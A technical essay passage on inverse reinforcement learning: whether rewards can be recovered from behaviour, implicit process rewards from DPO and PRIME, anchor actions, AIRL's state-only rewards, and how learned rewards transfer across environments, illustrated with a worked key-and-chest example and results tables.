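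The scoring models were also bad at solving problems themselves. The original model solved 45.2% of a set of test problems, but only 25.8% after DPO training. The one version that improved, to 46.6%, was the worst at choosing solutions. A policy that maximizes correctness minus a penalty for departing from the original model should solve more problems than the original. The DPO model's scores therefore can't be exact advantages for correctness, even though they help to choose among solutions.

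*AgentRM* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that act in an environment, defining an action's reward as its advantage. It trains on the progress the environment reports for each of 16 attempts at a task. If the environment's responses are partly random, the resulting scores have the same problem with luck as DPO does in conversations.

### Process scores in reinforcement learning

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses implicit process rewards during reinforcement learning and keeps updating them from the outcomes of new solutions. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, compared it with other methods and with a successor of their own. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

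| Base model | Outcome reward only | PRIME | Outcome reward plus DPO scores | Outcome reward plus Gao and colleagues' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 34.3% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.8% | 9.9% |

PRIME and DPO scores each beat the outcome reward on two models and did worse on the other two. Gao and colleagues blame how such scores are trained. The labels constrain only the total for a complete solution, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the labels equally well. In theory, correct totals for every possible response would determine the token scores. But training covers only a few responses to each prompt, so the division depends on how the network generalizes and can reflect formatting habits.

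To address this, the researchers also train on partial solutions. They take the log-ratio accumulated up to each token, divide it by the number of tokens so far, and train it to predict whether the full solution is correct. A good step may get a negative label because of a later mistake, but over many solutions the labels reflect how often each beginning leads to success. How often it does depends on which model completes it, so the researchers keep updating the scores as the model changes. During these updates, they also add an estimate of the prompt's value, based on how often the model solves the problem.

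This change made little difference to choosing among complete solutions but helped much more with finding mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the faulty step in a solution, Qwen3-0.6B's average score out of 100 rose from 25.4 with Yuan and colleagues' method to 39.1. Qwen3-8B's rose from 42.2 to 45.6. The test solutions were formatted differently from those in training, so Yuan and colleagues' method may have done poorly because of the format, much as implicit reward models fail on paraphrases.

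Gao and colleagues also found that a step's own log-ratio located mistakes better than the sum of log-ratios up to that step, for every implicit model they tried. This is expected if log-ratios approximate advantages. The sum approximates a Q-value, which stays low after a mistake even if the later steps are sound.

The new scores aren't exact advantages either. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues multiply the average log-ratio by the number of tokens, which turns it back into a sum, and score each token by how much the sum changes. If the average stays at 0.5, every token raises the sum by 0.5, even though the chance of success hasn't changed. A promising solution can therefore earn credit just for continuing, as it would with Q-values. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the change isn't a difference in probability. They rescale the scores and combine them with the verified outcome,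 which should limit the harm.

### Which results concern the misreading?

Most of the successes don't depend on whether the score is a reward or an advantage, and some of the failures have nothing to do with the difference:

| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Token-by-token credit beats giving every token the total | Useful shaping, mainly through less noise |
| A step's own log-ratio locates mistakes better than the running sum | Useful as an advantage |
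| Summed log-probabilities make models worse | Misreading: a soft advantage without its randomness bonus |
| Log-probabilities make writing formulaic | The same misreading, though it also shows that likely writing isn't always good writing |
| DPO models misjudge paraphrases | Poor generalization, not misreading |
| Implicit process rewards help to choose solutions | Cannot tell, since plain log-probabilities also help |
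| PRIME and DPO scores help some models and not others | Cannot tell |

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* gives a general reason for caution about the last two. A reward's measured effect also depends on the training algorithm, the data, the quality of value estimates and how the model samples its answers, so reported gains are hard to interpret and harder to reproduce.

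Theory predicts the most harm when an action no longer leads to what made it worthwhile, but none of these experiments tests that case. *Beyond Imitation* reused its prompts, and the mathematics studies kept rewarding correct answers. Razin and colleagues changed the wording and subject of responses, and Gao and colleagues changed their format, but nobody changed the goal or the consequences of an action while keeping the old scores. The closest evidence comes from Fu and colleagues' simulated robots, where rewards entangled with the original environment often failed in an altered one.

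A test with language models would not be difficult to design. Researchers could train step scores on problems where looking up a formula leads to a correct answer, then put the formula in the prompt and limit the number of steps, so that each lookup uses some of them up. If a model still looked up the formula with the old scores as its reward, it would be treating a means as an end. To rule out poor generalization, researchers would also have to check that the old scores were accurate on similar prompts that still required the lookup.

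## Can the reward be separated from the value of what comes next?

To turn a Q-value into a reward, an observer subtracts the discounted value of the next state. The difficulty is that a person's choices don't reveal that value. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much they leave open. Suppose an observer knows the dynamics, the discount γ and the temperature β, and has watched a softmax chooser for long enough to know all her choice probabilities. He can still assign any number v(s) to each state. For every such assignment, exactly one reward function produces both her choices and those values:

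r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

Any two rewards of this form differ by potential-based shaping, and no other reward explains the behavior. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving the corresponding result for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

The demonstrator's action probabilities can't determine the rewards uniquely, because there are more unknowns than independent facts. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the observer has only n(k − 1) independent facts, one too few for each state. A demonstrator who never errs reveals even less, because whatever she does is consistent with a constant reward, which makes all behavior optimal.

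In the house with the key and the chest, the end state has a value of zero, so the observer can choose two numbers: the value of the start and the value of holding the key. These three sets of rewards come from three such choices, and the first is the true one:

| State and action | She dislikes fetching the key | She likes leaving at the start | She likes the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: take the key | −1 | 0 | 2 |
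| Start: leave | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Key held: open the chest | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Key held: leave | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Value of the start | 3.066 | 4.066 | 3.066 |
| Value of holding the key | 4.018 | 4.018 | 1.018 |

In all three cases she takes the key 95.3% of the time and then opens the chest 98.2% of the time.

If the observer sets every v(s) to zero, the formula gives β log π, the soft advantage. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly do something similar by treating an action's probability as if it depended only on that action's own reward, which assumes that the demonstrator never looks ahead.

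### An action with a known reward

Economists usually fill the gap with an anchor action, whose reward they take as known in every state. If a₀ is that action, the Bellman equation and the softmax rule together give

V(s) = r(s,a₀) + γE[V(s') after a₀] − β log π(a₀|s)

The values are the only unknowns, and Kang proves that the equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. These values then determine the Q-values and rewards.

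Suppose the observer knows that leaving is worth 0 to the woman, with or without the key. Leaving also ends the episode, so the calculation is short:

V(key held) = −log π(leave | key held) = 4.018

V(start) = −log π(leave | start) = 3.066

Q(take) = V(start) + log π(take | start) = 3.066 − 0.048 = 3.018

r(take) = Q(take) − V(key held) = 3.018 − 4.018 = −1

The last line is the true penalty for fetching the key. The method works because the value of leaving is fixed, so the less often she leaves, the more value she must expect from staying.

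Kang and colleagues tested IQ-Learn on a simulated bus company that follows a model the economist John Rust published in 1987. The anchor action in that model is replacing the engine, and the price of a new engine is part of the model. Rust's method starts with a guess at the remaining costs, solves the Bellman equation for them, compares the predicted decisions with the recorded ones, and repeats with a better guess. Each guess requires solving the whole decision problem, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Hotz and Miller avoided this in 1993 by computing the differences between Q-values directly from the choice probabilities, as in the calculation above. However, their method needs a good estimate of the dynamics, and errors in that estimate accumulate over the simulated future.

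Kang calls the anchor a normalization and not a restriction because, for any softmax behavior, some reward with the assumed anchor fits it. That is true, but it also means that the observed choices can't show whether the anchor is right. If the woman likes the key, leaving with it is worth −3 to her. An observer who assumes 0 will still calculate a reward of −1 for fetching the key, and his predictions will be correct until the house changes. Support for an anchor therefore has to come from outside evidence, such as an invoice for an engine.

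The calculation also depends on the logarithm of a probability that may be very small. Suppose the observer knows the woman's behavior at the start exactly but has to estimate her behavior at the chest from 1,000 visits. He can expect her to leave without opening it about 18 times, give or take 4. If he counts 14 such visits, he will estimate the reward for taking the key as −1.25, and if he counts 22, as −0.80. If he never sees her leave without opening it, the formula gives holding the key an infinite value.

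In principle, the same calculation could recover token rewards from a language model trained with DPO. The anchor would be the token that ends a response, so the calculation would require knowing how the judge would rate the response if it ended at each point. Judges seldom rate half a sentence, so the anchor's reward would be hard to estimate. Its probability would also be hard to estimate, because models almost never stop in the middle of a sentence.

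### A score with two parts

Fu and colleagues tried to do without an anchor. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), gives every transition a score made of a reward part g and a potential part h:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

A classifier uses this score, f, to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's. It estimates the probability that a transition came from the demonstrator as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where π is the learner's policy. Classifier updates alternate with learner updates, which train the learner on f − log π(a|s). This rewards the learner for transitions that look like the demonstrator's and for keeping its choices random. If the learner ends up matching the demonstrator exactly, their transitions are indistinguishable, so the best classifier gives every transition a probability of one half. That requires f to equal the log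 of the demonstrator's choice probability, which is her soft advantage.

So far, the method has given us only what we could have learned by counting her choices. The reward has to come from splitting the advantage, which works because g depends only on the state. In the woman's case, we can attach rewards to states instead of actions. Carrying the key is worth −1, standing at the open chest is worth 4, and everything else is worth 0. Her choice probabilities are the same as before.

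Now g is the same for opening the chest and leaving with the key in hand, so the two actions differ only in where they lead. The log-odds of opening over leaving are 4, so h is 4 higher at the open chest than at the end. By the same reasoning at the start, h is 3.018 higher with the key in hand than at the end. Leaving with the key has a log-probability of −4.018, which equals g(key held) plus h(end) minus h(key held). So g(key held) is −4.018 + 3.018 = −1, the true reward. But g(start) remains unknown because no action leads to the start, so h can have any value there.

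Kang sets out what has to hold for the split to be right:

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The true reward and g both depend only on the state | Any h fits, because g can absorb the difference |
| Each action leads to one definite next state | The score varies with the outcome, but the advantage does not |
| Actions lead into every state, and the states are linked | Different groups of states can have different constants |
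| Training converges exactly | The score reflects an unfinished contest between classifier and learner |

Under these conditions, h equals the true value plus a constant c, and g equals the true reward plus (1 − γ)c.

Two states are linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The condition fails in a world where day and night always alternate. Adding 1 to the reward of every daytime state and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of every nighttime state doesn't change anyone's decisions, so behavior can't show whether a person prefers days to nights. Cao and colleagues also found that the original statement of the condition was unclear about the role of actions, and was too weak on some readings. For example, if a person has only one action, random transitions may link all the states, but she never makes a choice that anyone could learn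 from.

Random transitions make the problem harder in a second way. Later work replaces h(s') with its average over possible next states, which allows the score to match the advantage, but Kang notes that the split may still not be unique. It is unique only if the actions also differ enough in their consequences that no potential except a constant has the same average after every action.

### Testing the reward in a changed environment

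Fu and colleagues trained versions of AIRL with and without the restriction to states, then used each learned reward to train a new agent in an altered environment. In one test, an agent had learned to go around the left side of a wall to reach a target, but now had to go around the right side. In the other, a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forward lost the use of two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

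| What the researchers transferred | Maze with a moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied by GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, training on the state-only reward worked almost as well as training on the true one. The new agent trained on the state-action reward followed the old path, which the wall now blocked, and did slightly worse than a copied policy. The ant learned to turn its body and crawl forward on its hind legs when trained on the state-only reward, but didn't move forward at all when trained on the state-action reward.

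This is good evidence that the form of the reward mattered, since the two versions of AIRL were otherwise alike. Fu and colleagues also tried small random worlds in which only one state had a reward. The state-only version recovered that reward. The state-action version recovered a shaped advantage, and optimizing it after the dynamics changed was only marginally better than acting at random.

But restricting the reward to states isn't enough by itself. An older adversarial method, which evaluates whole episodes, scored about −42 in the maze and −43 with the ant even with a state-only reward, because it learned poorly. The restriction can also make imitation worse. On a simulated running robot in its original environment, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 without the restriction. Both transfer tasks also suited the assumption, since a target position and forward movement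 are easy to describe without referring to actions. A state-only reward can't represent a person's dislike of an act itself, regardless of the situation it leads to.

How the state is defined also affects whether a reward transfers. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) considers ants with different pairs of disabled legs and bases the reward on the movement of the torso. The torso moves in much the same way whichever legs are disabled, so the reward can transfer to an ant with a different disabled pair.

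### Watching the same person in another environment

A second environment can supply the missing information without an anchor or a restriction to states. The values of states may differ between the two environments, but the reward must be the same in both. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments are different enough, this requirement determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easy test for a suspected ambiguity. If shaping the reward with one non-constant potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward, the observer can't tell the new reward from the old one.

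Suppose the neighbor also watches the woman once the chest is gone and taking the key ends the episode. She now takes it 27% of the time, so the log-odds of taking it over leaving are −1, which must be the difference between the two rewards. In the original house the log-odds were 3.018, so the extra 4.018 must be the value of holding the key. From that value he can calculate that opening the chest is worth 4 and leaving with the key is worth 0.

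He can now rule out that she likes the key, since she would then take it 88% of the time. But he still can't tell whether she dislikes fetching it or likes leaving at the start, because both predict 27%. Nothing leads to the start in either house, so its value never affects a decision. To tell these apart, he would have to see her decide whether to go to the drawer. With an alternative worth 3.5, she would go to the drawer 39% of the time if she dislikes fetching the key and 64% of the time if she likes leaving.

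In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the requirement into a check that a computer can run. Each state-action pair gives one linear equation, and the unknowns are the values of the n states in each of the two environments. The observer can find the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1, which leaves only one unknown free.

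A change in the discount can serve the same purpose as a change in the dynamics. If the woman were in a hurry and her discount fell from 1 to 0.5, she would take the key 73% of the time in the original house, and her log-odds of taking it would fall from 3.018 to 1.009. The drop of 2.009 is half the value of holding the key, so that value is 4.018. Subtracting it from the original log-odds again gives a reward of −1 for fetching the key. Immediate rewards are easier to infer from an impatient person's choices. But the observer has to know both discounts, and if he compares two people, he must also assume that they want the same things.

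Deadlines also provide evidence. Cao and colleagues extend earlier work by Kim and others to people who have a known number of steps left. After the last step, only a final reward remains, which the method assumes is known. For example, a woman who has time for only one more step has no reason to fetch a key. If the rewards for actions don't change over time, comparing early and late decisions can separate those rewards from the values, provided that the available actions lead to enough different patterns of visits to states.

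Rolland and colleagues prove that, however many environments the observer uses, he can't recover the full reward if part of the state changes independently of everything the person does, as the weather or a stock market might. A farmer may love or hate rain, but if none of her actions affect it, her choices won't depend on that feeling. The observer can still learn from her choices how rain changes the relative value of her actions, such as planting and harvesting.

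### How different do the environments have to be?

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how misleading the condition can be when he has to estimate them. Their example has two states, one good and one bad, and two actions. In the first environment, the actions don't affect which state comes next. In the second, one action in the bad state slightly affects it. The rank condition holds, but the demonstrator acts almost at random in both environments, so a reward with the wrong sign fits her behavior almost perfectly.

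The mistake matters in a third environment, where she can choose whether to stay in the good state. With Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's discount of 0.9, a softmax agent with the true reward would leave the good state about 34% of the time, and one with the reversed reward about 64%. They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are, and prove that a reward learned in sufficiently different environments transfers to any dynamics. They also prove that a reward learned from one demonstrator can transfer when her environment changes slightly. This helps explain why a shaped reward may still work when friction increases a little but fail when a wall moves.

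Villin and colleagues measured the benefit of varied demonstrations in artificial worlds with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 environments it hadn't seen and recorded its worst shortfall in return, multiplied by 100:

| Method | Ten evenly varied environments | Ten unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
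| Behavioral cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward learned by cycling through all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in the most informative ones | 2.86 | 12.63 |

The reward learned in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator, even though people usually learn a reward so that it will transfer. In the evenly varied set, spreading the same number of demonstrations over ten environments reduced the shortfall by more than four fifths. In the unevenly varied set, cycling through the environments helped much less, and choosing the right ones mattered more.

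In another experiment, Villin and colleagues let their program choose among 100 mazes. It did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave room to move, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that she has no preference among the places she can still reach. In a solvable maze, she would seem to prefer the places closer to a goal. Removing the chest gives the same kind of evidence about the key.

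These experiments used simulated demonstrators that chose by softmax at a known temperature and had the same reward function in every maze. The worlds were small enough for exact calculation. Whether the approach works as well with people and large neural networks is still an open question.

### Do rewards that produce the same behavior really differ?

Someone might object that the woman has no true reward to recover. If all three descriptions predict exactly what she does, calling one of them her true reward adds nothing to the facts about her behavior.

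The objection is correct for an observer who only wants to predict what she does in the same house. But the descriptions predict different behavior if the chest disappeared, or if she had something better to do than go to the drawer. Anyone who changes the house can test these predictions.

Cao and colleagues connect this to an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People's decision rules depend on the circumstances they plan for, so a statistical model of past decisions may fail when a government changes its policy. Suppose a shopper buys ten bottles of detergent during a sale and none for the next two months. In a model that leaves out planning, the ten bottles may look like her usual response to a low price. If the store then made the low price permanent, the model would predict ten bottles every week, but she would no longer have a reason to stock up. Rolland and colleagues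 give an example from finance, where predicting how a tax on trades would affect investors requires knowing what they want from trading, not only how they trade now.

A more careful version of the objection would treat two rewards as the same only if they predict the same behavior in every possible environment. This leaves very little ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their own earlier proof that a reward transfers exactly to a full range of dynamics, including every small variation on some environment, only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. (That result concerns processes that never end. Where a person can end an episode early, even the constant affects her behavior.)

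The objection still has some force for things that nobody can influence. For example, no feasible experiment with the farmer's choices would show whether she enjoys rain. There could still be a fact of the matter, since she could tell us, but her choices are the wrong evidence for it.

### When a means becomes an end

Conversely, the observer may be wrong to insist that the key is only a means. After fetching it every day for twenty years, the woman may have become fond of it and lost interest in what the chest contains. Her rewards could drift from those of someone who dislikes fetching the key to those of someone who likes it. If her rewards stayed within the family that explains her choices, her behavior in the house would never change, and you could not tell from even a complete record of those twenty years that her ends had changed.

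Such an exact trade-off would be a coincidence, and most changes in what she values would change her behavior at least slightly. If fetching the key stopped being a nuisance and nothing else changed, she would take it 98.2% of the time instead of 95.3%. The neighbor could notice the difference but couldn't tell what had caused it, because she would behave the same way if fetching the key were still a nuisance and she had come to dislike leaving at the start.

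A second environment may not settle the question, because the method assumes that her rewards are the same in both. Suppose the neighbor watches her with the chest in place, and sees her without it only twenty years later, when she takes the key 88% of the time. He will infer that she likes the key. That may be true of her now, but his records fit equally well whether she liked it from the beginning or came to like it over the years. To find out, he would have had to watch her without the chest at the beginning too.
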